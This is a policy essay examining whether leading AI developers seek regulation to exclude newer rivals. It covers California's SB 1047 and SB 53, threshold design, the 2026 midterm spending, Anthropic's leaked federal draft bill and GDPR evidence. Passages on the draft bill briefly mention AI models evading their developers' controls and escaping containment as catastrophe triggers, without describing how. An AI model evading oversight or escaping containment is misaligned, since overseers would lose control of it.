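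Most of the accusers have interests of their own. LeCun's employer published open-weight models. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Fortune (2023) made the same point about other venture capitalists who opposed AI regulation.

### The reply that small companies are exempt

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. This does little to answer the charge, because a company can support most of a government's policies and still want one rule that hurts its rivals.

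Amodei gave a fuller answer in August 2026, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn reports that he pointed out that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Hassabis's plan also exempts non-frontier models, "say from startups or academia". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, this exemption sidesteps the accusation of capture.

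SB 53's revenue threshold weakens the accusation by Salop and Scheffman's test, because a rule that costs the leaders something and their smallest rivals nothing gives those rivals a slight advantage. SB 53 also lacks Yandle's usual signs of a self-serving rule, such as stricter limits for new factories than for old ones, and is more lenient towards new companies than established ones. A new developer that has raised billions from investors but sold very little would fall below the threshold, even if its model were among the most capable in the world.

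A company that can afford the computing power for a frontier model can probably also afford $20 million for compliance. Amodei thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because powerful models need so much computing power. If he is right, safety rules may add little to the barriers a new frontier developer already faces. Kahn argues more broadly that regulated industries can stay competitive. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, despite food-safety and labour laws that large chains probably find easier to follow. But opening a restaurant costs much less than starting a frontier developer, so the comparison is weak evidence about a market with only a handful of leaders.

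### Thresholds that sink

An exemption that protects start-ups today may not protect them in three years. Tech Trenches argues that a fixed threshold would come to cover smaller companies as AI becomes cheaper to develop. It cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the computing power needed to pre-train a model to a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds every year.

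How quickly a threshold becomes cheaper to reach depends on what it measures. Suppose that reaching a certain benchmark score and doing a training run of a certain number of operations each cost $100 million today. If efficiency triples every year, the cost of reaching the score falls by two-thirds each year. The run still takes the same number of operations, so it becomes cheaper only if computing power does. The table assumes that computing power becomes 30% cheaper each year, but leaves this out of the benchmark column, where costs would otherwise fall faster.

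| Years from now | Cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score | Cost of a fixed number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $70 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $49 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $34 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $24 million |

The argument is therefore strongest against thresholds based on benchmark scores, like the ones Hassabis proposes. He anticipated the problem and wrote that the standards body would update its thresholds regularly as AI improves. Tech Trenches replies that the leading developers would fund the body and would gain from slow updates. It calls for public funding instead, and for a law or public rulemaking to set how often the thresholds change.

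SB 53 protects smaller developers better than the European rules do because it includes a revenue threshold. More companies will be able to afford the amount of computing power specified in the law, but those below the revenue threshold will stay exempt from most duties. In Europe, the presumption that a model poses systemic risk depends on computing power alone, so it could gradually reach much smaller developers.

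Raising the threshold solves the problem for start-ups but can let dangerous models go untested. Suppose a model scores high enough in 2026 to need testing because it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the threshold has risen by 2029, a small company could release a model with the same ability without testing it. The weapon would be just as deadly, although better defences might have reduced the danger by then. Exempting companies with low revenue has the same weakness, since a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's.

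Developers therefore cannot answer every objection by pointing to exemptions for small companies. If they believe that an ability is dangerous in anyone's hands, they should want its threshold to stay fixed, and smaller companies will eventually reach it. If the threshold always rises with the frontier, small companies stay exempt, but the public is less protected from their models. A government could instead keep the threshold fixed and make the tests cheap. For example, it could run a free standard test for biological risks and require more expensive work only from developers whose models fail it.

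### A useful rule can also be a profitable one

Even if the critics are right that a safety rule would make Anthropic richer, the danger could still be real. Some drugs and some banks are dangerous, yet rules meant to make them safer can favour large, established companies. According to a summary in Conversable Economist (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman points out that established drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. Similarly, the Dodd-Frank reforms were meant to make American banks safer, and their cost drove many small banks out of business.

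A company's interest in a rule does make its warnings less informative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is real. They believe the company would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not. After a warning, the chance becomes

*(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 56%*

Now suppose the company profits so much from fear that it would give a warning 90% of the time, whether or not the danger was real. The chance that the danger is real then stays at 30%. A sceptic can therefore ignore the warning, but has no reason to think the danger less likely than before. The chance would fall below 30% only if the company were more likely to warn about false dangers than real ones.

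Independent evidence is more useful than the company's own statements. Hugging Face itself discovered the July break-in, so nobody has to trust a developer's motives to believe it happened.

Sacks, LeCun and the venture capitalists may all have had something to gain from lighter regulation, but that does not make their accusation false either. Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the claim that AI safety is merely a commercial tactic a "convenient line" for those in the White House who want to speed AI up.

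Yandle suggests looking at the details of a rule, because the companies that profit from it concentrate their efforts there. His favourite example is a 1977 American law that required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, including plants that burned clean coal. The law pleased environmentalists. It also pleased producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because power companies now had less reason to buy clean coal from the west. Coal smoke was harmful, but that did not explain why plants burning clean coal needed scrubbers. An AI law would deserve similar suspicion if it made every new model wait 30 days for tests but let companies keep selling untested older models with the same abilities.

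## Do leading developers in fact use regulation against newer rivals?

Leading AI developers have mostly lobbied for light rules on themselves, and only occasionally for rules that would burden newer companies more. The main exception is their support for measures against Chinese competitors. They have opposed one another on several important bills, which makes a shared plan to shut out newcomers unlikely.

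### What would count as evidence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, say regulatory capture occurs when industry influence brings about a policy that goes against the public interest. Under this definition, failed lobbying is not capture, and neither is a law that enriches Anthropic if legislators would have passed it anyway.

This definition covers both rules that are too weak and rules that keep competitors out. Sacks and LeCun accuse the companies of wanting to keep competitors out, so testing their accusation requires distinguishing the two kinds of rules.

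| Test | Supports the accusation | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company support rules that bind itself? | Only rules it already meets at little extra cost | Rules that cost it money or could stop its own releases |
| Who bears most of the burden? | Small or new companies | The leaders, with newcomers exempt |
| Does its private lobbying match its public statements? | In private it asks for wording that hurts rivals | It asks for the same thing in both |
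| Does entry fall after the rule takes effect? | Fewer new competitors appear than without the rule | Entry continues as before |

No single test is conclusive. A company may support a law that binds it because the law costs its rivals even more. It may also call for strict rules in public but ask for lenient ones in private. That is hypocritical, but it helps its rivals too if the lenient rules apply to everyone.

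### Altman's licence and OpenAI's lobbying in Europe

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a developer that broke safety standards. Licences are a classic barrier to entry, and OpenAI was then the best-known developer.

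Altman added that he did not want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. His threshold would have covered OpenAI first. A start-up could have ignored the agency for years, but would have needed permission once its models became good enough to compete with OpenAI's. The proposal does well on the first test and has a mixed result on the second.

A month later, Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI had told European officials that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The Act places its heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on high-risk systems. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk.

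OpenAI does badly on the third test because it privately asked for lighter treatment before Altman publicly called for licences. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since GPT-3 was much weaker than the future systems he wanted to license. More importantly, lighter rules for general-purpose models would also have helped OpenAI's competitors. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to avoid expensive rules, but it does little to show that the company wanted to impose them on others.

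Newer companies also have influence in Europe. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, gives the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a Mistral shareholder and adviser.

Altman later turned against government approval, telling another Senate hearing in May 2025 that requiring it before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. If OpenAI had wanted licences to keep out newcomers, dropping the idea then would have been strange, because it faced many more competitors than in 2023. His proposal for international certification in the summer of 2026 was at least his third position in just over three years.

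### Two California bills

California's SB 1047 gave the leading developers a chance to support a strict law that spared small companies. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. California enacted the milder SB 53 a year later.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
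| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Did not endorse it; asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| Google | Opposed it | No public endorsement |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after the governor signed it |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No public endorsement |

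OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and companies out of the state. Anthropic wanted the state to hold developers responsible for catastrophes instead of enforcing detailed safety rules beforehand, and legislators accepted some of its requests.

These positions are hard to reconcile with a strategy of using regulation to exclude newer rivals. The three largest companies opposed a bill that would have exempted almost all their smaller competitors, while Musk supported it although xAI was little more than a year old. He is not a typical start-up founder, and he had warned about AI long before he founded xAI. Still, if the bill had been designed to hold back newcomers, xAI should have been the most worried, as the newest of the five companies.

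Critics also said that SB 1047 would be hardest on developers of open-weight models. That could explain why Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its leading models, opposed the bill. But OpenAI and Google also opposed it, even though they sold access to closed models and should have welcomed a law that hurt Meta more than them.

One reason Newsom gave for rejecting the bill was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so exempted newcomers. He thought the narrow coverage might give the public a false sense of security about smaller models.

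Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence of its motives, because the law mainly required what the company already did. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic still preferred federal regulation to a "patchwork" of state rules but thought AI was advancing too quickly to wait for Washington.

Anthropic also opposed a measure that would have freed it from state rules. In June 2025, Republicans in Congress wanted to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei argued against the ban in the New York Times and called for a national transparency standard. He wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies similar to Anthropic's, but that companies might become less willing to disclose risks as their models grew more powerful. The Senate rejected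 the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Amodei's standard would have placed little burden on Anthropic, but it would not have hurt small companies much either. A harder version of the first test is whether Anthropic would support a law that let the government stop one of Anthropic's models. The draft bill the company wrote in 2026 provides some evidence on this.

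### Money on both sides of the midterms

Anthropic and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, funded opposing campaigns in the congressional elections of November 2026. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in start-ups, each gave the network $12.5 million in 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network raised $125 million in the second half of that year.

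The network wants one national framework for AI rather than a patchwork of state laws, its co-strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News for *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. On the other side, Public First Action supports candidates who want more government oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

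The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in a Democratic primary. A Leading the Future affiliate spent $8.3 million against him, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which relays CNBC's reporting. A group backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million to support him. He lost 35% to 39%.

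NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two sides after the election.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates elected | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't prove that its money had more effect. The winners Public First supported included Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53.

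This spending is some of the better evidence on the first test. Anthropic paid about $40 million to help elect people who want to regulate it more strictly, which would be a lot to spend on maintaining an image. The spending could still be a good investment if strict rules hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, but the rivals affected first would be large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta. The laws Anthropic has supported don't apply to most newer companies.

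The other side does not look like established companies trying to keep out start-ups either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors who fund start-ups campaigned together against the rules that supposedly protect OpenAI. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations do not establish OpenAI's official position, but it would be odd for him to spend $25 million against his company's interests.

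Some donors later became less enthusiastic. Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing the New York Times. Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into its own AI campaign, according to a post by the journalist Teddy Schleifer reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The donors may have noticed that voters distrusted AI and that attacking regulation was becoming a liability.

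### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft is unusually useful for the third test because Anthropic did not write it for the public.

It grew out of the Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), that framework applies to developers of very large models if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It exempts ordinary start-ups, but the spending rule can cover well-funded newcomers. A company with $50 million in revenue and a $1.2 billion research budget would be exempt from most of California's SB 53 but subject to Anthropic's rules. The framework therefore closes a gap in SB 53 but is also somewhat harder on new frontier developers.

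The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 covers. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could stop a model on its own.

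Shakeel Hashim objected to the details of that procedure in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

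Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards or licensing requirements | Register with the Commerce Department but can certify themselves |
| Detailed rules later | Gives officials strong powers to write them | Gives officials almost none |
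| Stopping a model | Stronger emergency powers | Only through a federal court |
| State laws | Overrides new duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Overrides laws in the same areas and stops states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |

The rule on evaluators is a serious weakness. Companies could choose and pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors under the system that produced so many false readings. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

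The draft is stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim praised its provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Bullock liked that it gives auditors better access to information. In comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the draft "pretty reasonable" and gave Anthropic some credit for proposing a bill at all. Ketan Ramakrishnan, another critic quoted there, called it "astonishingly bad".

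Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than it worried about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. Bullock suggested a less cynical explanation: the powers that the draft weakens are the easiest for a hostile president to abuse, and Anthropic had reason to worry about that after the government forced it to disable two models in June. This would justify a role for the courts, but it does not explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

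Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the critics in a post that thezvi reproduces. He described the draft as an early version for discussion, shared with a few congressional offices. He defended court review because the power to halt a model is substantial and could be abused, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that officials never use the power. He added that a court could also stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, and that the bill would leave export controls in place.

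Cimino conceded the most on state laws. He said the bill should make clearer that states keep an important role, for instance in setting standards for evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to US Congress* describes the draft as contradicting Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". That statement left room for a strong federal law to override state laws, but critics argue that the draft was not strong. Anthropic asked for less in private than its public campaign for tough regulation had led many supporters to expect.

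On 30 November, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic may have changed its position because of the criticism, but by then a bill that overrode state laws also had much less chance of passing. Democrats, who mostly resisted weakening those laws, had won both houses of Congress in the meantime, and on 19 November Trahan had announced that her own bill would leave stricter state laws in force.

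The leaked draft doesn't fit the usual accusation against Anthropic well. Most newcomers would have been exempt, and the rest would have had the same lenient audits and protection from officials as Anthropic. If Congress had passed the draft and the critics were right about its effects, the result would have been regulatory capture through weak regulation.

### Measures against Chinese competitors

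Some of the developers' other requests do hurt only their rivals. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills intended to hold back Chinese AI, and Mowshowitz also supports these bills. Export restrictions on advanced chips make it harder for Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to train better models, while American developers can still buy the chips.

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-controlled. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had recommended considering a ban on models made in China. OpenAI replied that it did not want to stop people from using such models and was asking for export rule changes to keep risky Chinese technology out of data centres abroad.

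On the second test, these are the clearest examples of companies supporting rules that fall mainly on newer rivals. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and competes with the American companies partly by offering cheap open-weight models. But people who wouldn't benefit from weaker Chinese competition also support chip controls because they worry about China's military.

### What researchers have found

Experts on AI policy were also more worried about weak regulation than about rules that shut out newer rivals. Wei and colleagues asked 17 experts from universities, government and civil society which outcomes would count as regulatory capture and how the industry was pursuing those outcomes. Their main concerns were that AI would go unregulated, that the rules would be weak or that they would emphasise some goals at the expense of others.

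The experts most often mentioned four ways in which companies influence policy:

- setting the agenda, for example by spreading arguments against regulation or supplying the default standards and measurements (15 of 17 interviews);
- advocacy, such as lobbying legislators (13);
- influence over academic research (10);
- control over which information policymakers receive (9).

Agenda-setting is relevant here because companies wrote the safety frameworks that legislators later copied. A rule can reflect the industry's priorities even if nobody lobbies for a particular clause.

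The numbers count interviews and do not measure how well each method works. Wei and colleagues interviewed nobody from industry, so the study lacks the views of start-up founders worried about barriers to entry. It also dates from 2024, before SB 53 and the large campaign donations. They do discuss the older theory of capture, in which rules protect established companies, and they question the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of seeking such rules.

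Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in news reports in 2026. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture, in five categories, from earlier research and reporting. They tested the list on 25 articles and then applied it to 75 from Reuters, reading and labelling each by hand. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in the 100 articles.

The most common categories were influence over public debate and "elusion of law", which includes violations and contentious interpretations of privacy, copyright, labour and antitrust law. Companies and governments most often argued that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest requires less of it. Companies normally use these arguments to avoid rules, so the results again suggest that they want weaker regulation.

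The figure of 249 does not measure how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to measure this. The count depends on which events Reuters chose to cover, and it does not show whether the lobbying worked. It also includes companies ignoring existing laws, which would meet Wei and colleagues' definition only if it changed a policy. Because Birhane and colleagues use "Big AI" to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek as well as Google and Microsoft, the totals do not show whether older companies were acting against newer ones.

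A dispute in Colorado shows how companies resist rules. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over an AI law the state had passed in 2024. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the governor signed a replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change, but xAI was clearly trying to escape a rule rather than impose one on others.

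### What Europe's privacy law did to competition

A rule can reduce competition even if no company intended that result. The best-known measurements of this effect in the digital economy concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the European Union began to enforce in May 2018.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). They estimated that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, caused about a third of the available apps to leave. In the quarters after the law took effect, the number of new apps fell by half.

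*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. The websites' use of suppliers for European visitors fell by 15% in the week after enforcement of the GDPR began. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%.

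Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. A market split equally among four companies scores 2,500. If one company grows to 43% and the others shrink to 19% each, the score rises about 17%, to 2,932. In the real market, suppliers owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase. The overall increase had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely.

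Both companies had lobbied against parts of the GDPR, yet both gained market share from it, at least for a while. A rule's effects therefore do not show what a company wanted. If fewer companies entered the market under an AI law, that would not prove that Anthropic had planned it.

The results probably transfer only partly to frontier AI. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a single person with one app, whereas SB 53 exempts small developers from most of its duties. Many apps also cost very little to build, so a modest legal expense can make one unprofitable. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to abandon it because it has to publish a framework.

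The websites' behaviour may be a better guide. A website could get into trouble for what its suppliers did with personal data, which may have made well-known suppliers look safer. A hospital or bank that is held responsible for its AI system might similarly prefer a well-known developer, even if the law exempts smaller developers.

### Too few companies to measure

Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of what frontier AI laws cost companies or how many have left a market because of them. The most prominent figure in the American debate is a November 2025 estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate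 depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate does not separate frontier safety laws from the 131 state AI bills that the group counted as enacted in 2025.

Matt Schruers, who runs the association, argued at a debate on 1 December 2026 that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and could lead some services to leave certain states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is plausible for rules that apply to small businesses, such as the age-verification requirements he mentioned, but it is a prediction, and SB 53 mostly exempts small businesses.

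SB 53 had been in force for only eleven months by then. Even after several years, researchers will have trouble detecting an effect on entry because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose that without the law, an average of two new companies a year would grow large enough to fall fully under it, each independently of the others. The chance of a year with none would still be 14%. If the law cut the average to one, that chance would rise to 37%, so a year without a new competitor could easily happen in either case. Janssen and her colleagues could detect the GDPR's effect partly because they had millions of apps to count.
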